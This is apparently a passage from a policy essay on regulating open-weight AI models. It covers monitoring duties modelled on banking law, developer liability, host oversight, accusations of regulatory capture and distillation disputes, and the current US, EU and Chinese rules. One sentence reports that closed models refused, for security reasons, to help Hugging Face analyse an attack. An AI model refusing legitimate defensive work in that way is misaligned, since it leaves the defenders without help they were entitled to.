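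FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to make this approach more explicit. Under the proposal, a programme could be effective without preventing every minor misuse, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). Regulators would concentrate on banks that never set up a proper programme. If a bank had set one up, they would generally act only after a "significant or systemic failure" in running it, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

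Wheeler wants a similar system for AI. Companies that sell access to models on a large scale would identify their customers and watch for misuse such as malware, weapons work and fraud. They would report suspicious use to a central agency, whose examiners would test the monitoring. Closed developers already do some of this voluntarily. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. The company banned the accounts, built a detector for similar behaviour and shared technical clues with the authorities. It could do this because the requests went through its service, whereas nobody else would have seen them if the criminal had run a private copy of an open model.

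### An adequate programme for a developer who sees no use

An open-weight developer might be able to meet the banking standard, because the standard depends on what a company could reasonably do. A bank does not have to track banknotes after a customer withdraws them. Similarly, an open-weight developer's programme could cover the points where the developer still has some control, including its own paid service, its download page, its contracts with hosts and the reports it receives.

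The developer of an open-weight model could test it with the safeguards removed, staff an address for reports of misuse, and regularly review the modified versions that people publish. When it learned of a serious flaw, it could warn hosts the same day and offer a corrected version. An examiner could ask for evidence of each step, such as the date of a warning or the number of hosts that received it. A developer that ignored fifty credible reports would fail even if it could not have stopped any of the users involved.

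The comparison with banknotes is generous to the developer, though, because a customer can spend a withdrawn $100 only once, while every copy of a model has all of its abilities and can be copied again. A regulator might also argue that the developer chose to give up its ability to monitor users when it published the weights, and that a programme with such a large gap is inadequate by design. TD Bank's lack of a system for monitoring Zelle payments did not excuse it.

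The developer's best answer is that TD Bank could have built such a system and still offered Zelle, but nobody can monitor private copies of a model and still let people run it freely. The word "adequate" could support either side. If Congress copied the banking standard without settling this point, examiners could end open releases by how they interpreted that word, without Congress having voted for a ban. To settle it, the law would have to state that publishing weights does not by itself make a programme inadequate, or name the abilities that make a model too dangerous to publish.

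### Responsibility for what users do

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2024) argues that a rule that applies equally to all developers can still fall mainly on open ones if it makes developers responsible for downstream use, meaning what others do with a model after release. Suppose one person uses a closed model to write fraudulent emails and another does the same with an open model. The closed model's developer can detect the first person and improve its filters. If the law makes both developers pay for the harm, the open model's developer has far fewer ways to reduce what it owes.

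Similarly, a closed developer can meet a requirement to mark AI-generated material by adding the mark on its own servers, but someone running open weights can often switch the mark off.

A rule that burdens open developers more than closed ones can still be fair, because the ability to withdraw a dangerous model protects the public and open developers lack it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted policymakers to consider marginal risk, the extra danger an open model creates compared with closed models and other tools such as web search. In April 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed this extra risk, but warned that the balance could change with later models. Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking skills a year later, so Ball's judgement needs reassessing as open models approach the same level.

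California's vetoed SB 1047 was the main test of this argument. Early versions of its shutdown requirement could be read as covering every copy of a model, including modified copies on other people's computers. Under that reading, no open-weight developer could have complied. After supporters of open models objected, legislators limited the requirement to the developer's own training and to models and modified versions it controlled.

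Developers could have obeyed the amended clause, but it would have done little about a dangerous open model. A developer could have met the requirement by switching off its own machines while thousands of other copies kept running. Adapting such duties to open weights generally has this problem, because limiting a duty to what the developer controls makes it possible to perform but removes the protection it was meant to give the public.

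SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor modified versions, including other people's, caused catastrophic harm. The exception was a version that someone else had trained so much further that it counted as a new model. Reasonable care does not necessarily mean preventing every such harm, but an open-weight developer could not have known in advance what a court would require. The governor's veto did not settle what the standard would require, because his main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

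The American state laws passed since then largely avoid the problem. California's SB 53 has no shutdown duty, and an open-weight developer can meet its requirements for safety plans and incident reports. In exchange, California gave up control over released models. Europe kept more control, but once the weights are public, a developer ordered to withdraw a model can only end its own distribution and sales.

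### Prosecuting the authors of Tornado Cash

American prosecutors have already tried to hold software developers responsible for a financial service, Tornado Cash, that the developers said they could not control. Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. Many users pay equal amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, so an observer cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. The pools run on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a public network. After the founders made the main contracts permanent, nobody could change or remove them.

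The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, citing its use by North Korean hackers. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) explains why an appeals court overturned the sanctions on the mixer's permanent smart contracts in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' property, and the court held that code which nobody can own, alter or keep others from using is not property. The judges also noted that the contracts had kept working for the North Koreans despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

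Roman Storm, one of the three founders, went on trial on criminal charges that summer. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, said that the service had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds and earned the founders more than $12 million. It also said that Storm had paid for essential infrastructure, promoted the service and kept running it after the FBI publicly linked stolen funds to North Korea. Storm's lawyers replied that users always controlled their own money and that the developers could not control the contracts after releasing them, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers of such software.

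In August 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions. In August 2026, the judge set a retrial on those two charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm's request for an acquittal was still undecided, so the conviction could still be overturned. His lawyers have also pointed the judge to a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for music piracy by some of its customers.

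Official policy has meanwhile moved towards protecting some developers. Fintech and Digital Assets' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (2025) reports a speech in which Matthew Galeotti, a Justice Department official, said the department's view was that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said the department would not bring even the charge on which the jury had convicted Storm if the software was truly decentralized and no third party had custody and control of users' assets.

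A speech does not bind courts or later administrations, so developers want a law. The Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill, has a contested clause on when prosecutors can charge developers with unlicensed money transmission if they never hold users' money. *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (Crypto in America, 2026) reported that two prosecutors' associations still resisted the clause. The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*).

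Storm's conviction does not establish that a developer of open software must identify and monitor its users. The charge concerned moving money that he knew came from crime, and prosecutors presented evidence of specific knowledge, continuing work and profit. A researcher who publishes a model and earns nothing from it is in a very different position. A developer would be closer to Storm's position if it collected fees from a host while knowing that a criminal group was using the model there.

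American law also has no licence for "transmitting" AI answers, so prosecutors would need another statute. The sanctions ruling doesn't apply neatly to open weights either. The court distinguished the contracts from patents and copyrights, whose owners keep legal rights. Moonshot claims such rights when it demands agreements from large hosts, so a court might treat its models as property. The contracts also run by themselves on a public network, whereas somebody has to supply the computers that run a model, and a law can apply to that person.

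### Moving the duties to hosts

Legislators could instead give the monitoring duties to hosts, as Thomas suggests, because hosts can see their customers' requests. A host can also replace a flawed version of a model or stop offering it. Wheeler thinks private use of frontier models is "not a serious concern" because most of them are too large to run without a host.

A developer and its hosts could divide the work as financial institutions do under banking law. Federal rules (eCFR) let a bank rely on another financial institution's identity checks if doing so is reasonable and a federal regulator supervises the other institution. The other institution must also agree by contract to certify every year that it has carried out its programme. An open-weight developer's licence could require similar certificates from hosts. If a host lied, the regulator would punish the host, and the developer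 would meet its duty by checking the certificate and ending the agreement.

Hosts would face some problems that banks do not. A bank can set its software to flag transfers above a certain amount, but a host has no similar threshold for identifying dangerous requests for information. A biology student and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. If hosts feared billion-dollar fines, they would probably report both, just as banks protect themselves by filing many reports that nobody reads. Many businesses choose open models to keep their data private and would dislike having a host inspect it. The fixed cost of monitoring would also burden small hosts the most.

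An attacker could also split a job among several hosts, sending one a request to find a software flaw, another a request to write code that exploits it, and a third a request to hide the traffic. Each request could look like ordinary security work. Money launderers divide large sums among several banks for the same reason, so a central agency needs to receive the banks' reports and compare them. Regulating hosts would require a similar agency, with the technical staff to recognize the combined attack.

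Private copies, which hosts cannot monitor, may account for a small share of all use but a large share of dangerous use, because criminals have a reason to avoid being watched. Suppose 95 per cent of requests to an open model go through hosts that detect 90 per cent of the serious misuse on their services. The hosts would detect about 86 per cent of all serious misuse if it were spread evenly across requests, but only 45 per cent if half of it took place on private copies.

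Running a frontier model privately is expensive for a hobbyist, but not for an organized criminal group. Sixteen AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, with room for the model's working data. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, they would cost about $1,150 a day. The group would need some technical skill, and the company renting out the chips could check the group's identity. But the company usually does not look at what its customers run, and a group that bought its own machines would avoid the identity check too.

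Wheeler's proposal also would not cover foreign hosts. The US government could forbid American companies to buy from unsupervised hosts abroad, as it restricts dealings with some foreign banks, but criminals would ignore that rule too. More people will be able to do without a host as smaller models reach the abilities of today's largest ones and fit on cheaper machines. Rules for hosts therefore cannot replace deciding, before release, whether to publish the weights of a model whose misuse could kill thousands of people.

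## Are the largest developers using regulation to shut out open models?

Companies that sell closed models would profit if governments restricted open-weight ones, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned officials in Washington about powerful open models. Critics therefore suspect them of using safety rules to get rid of cheaper competitors. Public evidence so far does not show either company asking for a ban, and Anthropic's proposals would spare small developers. The proposals would do much less to spare large Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose models now compete seriously with Claude.

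### How a company can gain from a rule that binds it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. A few companies may each gain millions from a rule that costs each customer a few dollars, so the companies have more reason to lobby than their customers do. One favour they want is protection from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, did not approve any new major long-distance airlines in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

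Another favour an industry can seek from government is help against substitutes. In Stigler's example, butter makers want the government to suppress margarine, which competes with butter, but encourage bread, which people eat with it. Open-weight models compete with the products of companies that sell closed models, but they can benefit Nvidia because people need chips to run them.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company may want a rule that costs it money. In the earlier pricing example, hosts sold an open model for $1 a unit, and a closed developer could charge $4 because its answers were worth $3 more. If a new rule adds $0.50 a unit to the hosts' costs and they pass it on, the closed developer can charge $4.50. Even if complying costs the closed developer $0.20 a unit, its profit rises by $0.30 a unit. A company's willingness to obey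 a rule therefore doesn't prove that it has no commercial motive.

Such rules often have sincere supporters too. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that bans on selling alcohol on Sundays served both Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted the legal shops closed. Politicians could please both groups and cite only the Baptists' reasons. An AI company can have both kinds of motive, since its leaders may fear a man-made pandemic and also own shares that would rise if an open model disappeared.

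The most useful evidence comes from choices where safety and profit conflict. A company that mainly cares about safety should accept exemptions for harmless competitors, support limits on its own best models, and ask for the same rules in private as in public. One that mainly wants to exclude rivals would prefer rules that restrict open models whether or not they are dangerous.

### The accusation

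In July 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made the most detailed case that the largest developers are using regulation to shut out open models. The dispute is about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing to Claude. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) argued that Anthropic's complaints may have started as a genuine business concern but had become "the definition of regulatory capture". He said Anthropic had sent officials strong recommendations with little technical evidence, and would be much safer commercially if the government banned the companies it accused. Under such a ban, he argued, American start-ups that host, adapt or build on Chinese models would lose the steady improvements they rely on.

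Lambert also expected government reviews to move more slowly for open models, partly because closed developers lobby more effectively. Nobody owns open-source AI as a whole, so each of its many users has only a small reason to defend it, as Stigler's theory would predict. Lambert thought the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay the next generation of open models within six months. That had not happened by early December, and Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks earlier.

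In March 2026 David Sacks made the broader charge that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips, though he allowed that its reasons might be ideological (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). By July he was warning of "bureaucratic controls" driven partly by companies seeking regulatory capture, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In August he predicted that an AI regulator would work like the DMV, the American licensing office known for its queues (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks opposes centralizing frontier AI because it is so powerful, and he believes Amodei opposes distributing it for the same reason.

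Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has made similar accusations for longer. In November 2025, after Anthropic publicized a cyberattack that used its model, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the Llama models, wrote that people were scaring legislators so that open models would be "regulated out of existence" (Fortune (2025)). A year later, as chair of AMI Labs, he wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating dangers since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to make open models illegal and stay in control (Faisal (2026), *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). When the government restricted Anthropic's own models in June 2026, LeCun opposed that too, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

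Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI support could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*). He has less to gain from this charge because he has invested in Anthropic.

These critics mostly infer motives from who would benefit. An Axios report, relayed by the marketing news site PPC Land, contains more direct evidence. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies asked officials every three to five months to ban open-source models. A company that did this while publicly supporting open models would fail the test of asking for the same thing in private as in public. But the source did not name the labs, and "allies" could mean almost anyone. Officials worried about stifling innovation also blocked several earlier plans to restrict Chinese models.

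Dean Ball, who had just become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, guessed in a public post that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models (Business Insider). A bank's lawyers might then advise against using Kimi K3 even though no law forbade it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) calls this protectionism without the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary trade case, a government must show that a foreign product is unfairly cheap and has harmed domestic producers. Ball was predicting what officials would do, so his post does not prove that OpenAI lobbied for it, but it shows that a senior employee saw how vague threats could work.

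### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company can distil Claude by sending it a large number of prompts on a subject such as coding and training its own model to imitate the answers. It can also have Claude grade the new model's work. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

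| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers with thousands of accounts. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

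After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions, as Stout recounts.

Lambert argues that a company with such powerful technology should be able to secure its own service. Stout agrees that the company is best placed to stop the copying, because it can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. If the government restricted open models instead, closed developers would have less reason to fix their security.

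But the task is harder than Lambert suggests. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The company says it can often identify such accounts only after they have copied a lot, and that new ones quickly replace those it bans. Sharing information between developers and cloud companies would therefore help, and would not require restricting open models.

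Whether action against distillation shuts out open models depends more on the remedy than on the complaint. A developer can distil Claude and keep the resulting model closed, or train a model independently and publish it. Fines or lawsuits for fraudulent access would affect only the companies that committed it, while a ban on Chinese open-weight models would also affect companies that had copied nothing. Sanctions fall somewhere in between. Stout notes that export restrictions on Moonshot would not stop an American from downloading its model. Financial sanctions could go further by stopping large American hosts from paying Moonshot the fees its licence requires.

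Anthropic's critics also see some hypocrisy. The company settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), which makes it an awkward defender of intellectual property. But it could have mistreated authors and still be right that somebody defrauded it.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July, while the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and organizations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open models. Its first signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also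 asks the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures.

The signers admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argued that openness still improves safety, because defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and outsiders can find flaws that a closed developer might miss. The July attack on Hugging Face was a good example of the defenders' problem. Closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models on its own machines (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*).

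Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organizations, including Amazon and SpaceX, had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Apple, Oracle, Salesforce and Anthropic were not on the list, and Anthropic's absence drew the most attention.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubted the motives on all sides and pointed out that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia may come to need open-model users even more, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on its chips.

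| Company | Main interest in open models | Response to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More models create more demand for chips | Signed at the start |
| Microsoft | Cheap models increase demand for its cloud and software | Signed at the start |
| Replit | Cheaper models to build its coding service on | Signed at the start |
| Google | Open models compete with its closed ones but use its cloud | Joined within days |
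| OpenAI | Open models compete with its main business, though it also publishes some | Joined within days |
| Anthropic | Open models compete with its main business | Did not sign |

OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had just had to delay GPT-5.6, may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. In October, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised businesses to prefer Western models for cybersecurity, according to Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of a Bloomberg report. Her advice does not contradict the letter, since a company can warn customers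 about a product without wanting it banned. But signing the letter required little of OpenAI and committed it to nothing specific.

For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is weak evidence that it is trying to shut out open models. A company with that aim could have signed, avoided a week of bad publicity and continued to lobby quietly.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter's signers that open models widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition, but said criminals and hostile governments would ignore the ban.

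He most fears that an authoritarian government could build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. This danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop industrial-scale distillation because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

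Amodei also wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the last meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees here with the letter's signers, who stress the safety benefits of openness. He thinks open models could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He would use tests to determine whether each model helps attackers more than defenders.

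Two weeks before Amodei's reply, Lambert had written that Anthropic was "effectively" asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models. Amodei rejected such a ban, so the simplest version of the accusation is wrong, at least as a description of Anthropic's public position. But he did not specify what the government should do to companies that distil, and his post is compatible with both sanctions and better information-sharing.

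A more serious difficulty with Amodei's testing proposal is that it depends on China. Amodei accepts that tests would need to be global to work, and he hopes China will cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. If China refused, the United States could still forbid American hosts to offer Chinese models that had failed or skipped the tests. Criminals could download those models anyway, while American businesses would lose an alternative to Claude. Without China's cooperation, mandatory testing could therefore have much the same effect as the ban that Amodei calls protectionist.

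### Whom the proposals would spare

Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies, so they don't fit the complaint that it wants to overload start-ups with paperwork very well. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, makes that complaint in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compares Anthropic to a drug maker that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic copies, and argues that a ten-person start-up could not handle the compliance rules Amodei wants. But the disclosure rules Anthropic proposed in 2025 applied only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending, according to PPC Land. Its 2026 framework added heavier duties but raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, whereas a company trying to burden start-ups would have lowered it.

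According to Kahn, Amodei wrote in August that Anthropic tries to slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. The thresholds support this claim for small companies. But exempting a ten-person start-up does Anthropic little harm, because the start-up is unlikely to take many of its customers. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web-interface coding, at roughly 40 per cent lower cost. A revenue or spending threshold may not exempt a company that can build such a model.

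Hassabis's plan would select models by their test scores, so a small developer would not be exempt if its open model were capable enough. That makes sense for safety, since a developer's lack of money does not make its model less dangerous. But it also means that incumbents should not write the tests alone, because they could set the threshold just above their own published models and just below a rival's next one, or require safeguards that only a closed service can have.

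Reserving seats for open-source developers on a regulator's board would make it harder for large developers to use regulation to shut out open models, and a company's support for such seats would be good evidence of its intentions. Thomas's plan for a self-regulatory organization would instead give foreign developers no vote and leave companies that deploy open-weight models outside the organization. Moonshot's models could therefore face tests written partly by its competitors, even if none of them meant to exclude it.

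Open developers have some access to officials. At a June meeting about the government's new review programme, a representative of Reflection AI, an American company that plans to publish open models, argued for exemptions based on what the models can do, according to a report Lambert quotes. The framework that the administration finished in August reportedly did not restrict open models after their release, which is some evidence that closed developers had not captured the process by then.

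### Money in Washington

Lobbying disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading closed developers, spent much more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

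Supporters of the open-weights letter also spend heavily on lobbying. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals also cover lobbying on data centres, taxes and many other issues, so they don't show who spent most on lobbying about open models. But they make it hard to argue that closed developers are simply outspending everyone else.

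Much more money goes into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The donors, who do not all want the same laws, included OpenAI, Anthropic and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that had signed the letter.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked Bores, who lost. Stigler's theory applies best when an industry agrees on what it wants, but in this race groups linked to two AI companies opposed each other.

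### Rules that cost the proposer

The two companies also disagree about how strict the rules should be. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those requirements, as Axios reported. The stricter bill would have meant more work for Anthropic, but Salop and Scheffman's reasoning applies here too. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can easily pay for two tests a year, and might gain if the same tests were difficult for an open-weight rival.

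Events in June were a harder test of Anthropic's sincerity. The government's export controls kept Fable and Mythos off the market for nearly three weeks after Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a security flaw. Despite that experience of needing Washington's approval, Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing a month later. A purely commercial company might have changed its mind, unless it expected to fare better under published rules than improvised ones.

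Amodei also signed a statement with more than 1,300 other employees of frontier AI companies asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). If only the leading companies slowed down, open models a few months behind could catch up, and Anthropic would lose much of the advantage its customers pay for. The leaders could keep their lead for longer if everyone slowed down. Anthropic showed that it prefers a slowdown that binds everyone when it dropped the safety commitment that bound only itself. This preference doesn't reveal its motive, because a company would want its rivals to slow down whether it feared the technology or the competition.

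## Do current rules burden open models or exempt them?

Current rules mostly exempt open-weight models or treat them like closed ones. The US testing framework does not cover them, US state laws apply equally to open and closed models, and the EU AI Act exempts less powerful open models from some paperwork. China's draft export controls also include allowances for open releases. The most serious legal threat to open models comes from US proposals to ban Chinese ones, because a developer cannot comply with a ban through more careful testing.

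### The American exemption

White House officials described the new testing framework to leading AI companies on 4 August 2026. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asks companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and exempts open models from US companies such as Nvidia. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three people who knew the policy. The government will not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework either, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese-developed open-weight AI models from govt safety testing*. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that a voluntary system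 "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models).

A company planning an open release cannot count on this exemption lasting. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering extending the framework to open models. Because the framework is secret, they could change it without telling the public. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, although Nvidia and Meta, which both publish weights, reportedly attended.

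American export law protects open models more firmly. Export controls like those that took Fable 5 off the market generally don't cover published technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that a January 2025 rule on exporting closed models' weights explicitly excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule a few months later, but the general exclusion for published technology is much older and remains. It protects a model only after publication, so officials could still pressure a developer that had announced a release.

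### Europe, the states and China

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of an open-source general-purpose model does not need to prepare technical documents for the authorities or an information pack for companies that build on the model. A developer outside Europe also does not need to appoint a European representative. Open-source developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their model's training data.

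This relief ends if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. A capable model might still qualify, and Reflection AI's first open model, Beam, probably falls below the threshold. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). By the earlier formula, C ≈ 6 × N × D, it would reach the threshold after about 72 trillion training tokens, twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models. This estimate assumes that Reflection did not do a great deal of other training.

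The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines deny the EU's open-source exemption to models whose licences restrict who may use them or require separate commercial agreements. Many models that politicians call open source would not qualify. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't, even if its training stayed below 10^25 operations, because Moonshot requires an agreement with large hosts.

California's SB 53 does not exempt open models. The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers open releases as well as paid services. An open-weight developer above the computing and revenue thresholds must meet the same requirements for a safety framework and model reports as OpenAI. New York and Illinois use much the same definitions, so open-weight developers there should have the same duties as closed ones.

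Even where rules treat open and closed models equally on paper, they favour open models in one respect, because California's duty to report harmful thefts of model weights has little effect when anyone may download them. The computing threshold also probably exempts most open models. If most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, developers with fewer chips are unlikely to have used more. California would also struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no business in the state.

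China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Moonshot could therefore leave Kimi K3 online without a licence, but the exemption would not cover a model it has not yet published. The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that the government wants some control over new releases of the listed technologies. China's controls might then cut off the supply of new Chinese open models even without an American ban.

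| Rule | Does openness reduce the developer's duties? | What else decides which duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Yes, open models need no review | Hacking skill |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but only without systemic risk | Computing, official designation, licence terms |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | Computing and revenue |
| China's draft export controls | Yes, fully for published technology and partly for new releases | Whether the technology is on the list of 23 |

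### Lambert's forecast after five months

On 12 July, Lambert forecast that within six months a ban or indefinite delay would apply to any open model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. About five weeks of that period remain.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. *Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's own newsletter, Interconnects, estimated that the model had cut the lead of closed or American developers from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Washington spent the following days discussing a ban on Chinese models, but Moonshot published the weights on schedule, and American customers could soon buy access from several hosts. The August framework exempted open models. As of mid-October, Zhou had found neither a general commercial ban nor any new trade blacklisting over distillation.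 Moonshot released the stronger K3.1 Pro in November.

Lambert thought the main reason for a ban would be an open model matching Anthropic's Mythos. This has now happened in at least one skill. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), but the government did not ban the model.

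The forecast was more accurate about the direction of the restrictions than about their scale. Lambert had heard about a possible executive order that would probably cover only Chinese models and the government's own use of them. The Department of Homeland Security later issued a similar but narrower restriction, banning DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems. The House Select Committee on China announced the ban in October (*DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

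The danger Lambert warned about may have been real even though his prediction failed, because warnings can change what happens. He had urged supporters of open models to form a coalition, and the open-weights letter appeared 12 days later. He had also hoped that an American company would release a strong open model, so that people would stop treating openness as a Chinese threat. Reflection released Beam in October, though I have seen no evidence that it matches the best Chinese models.

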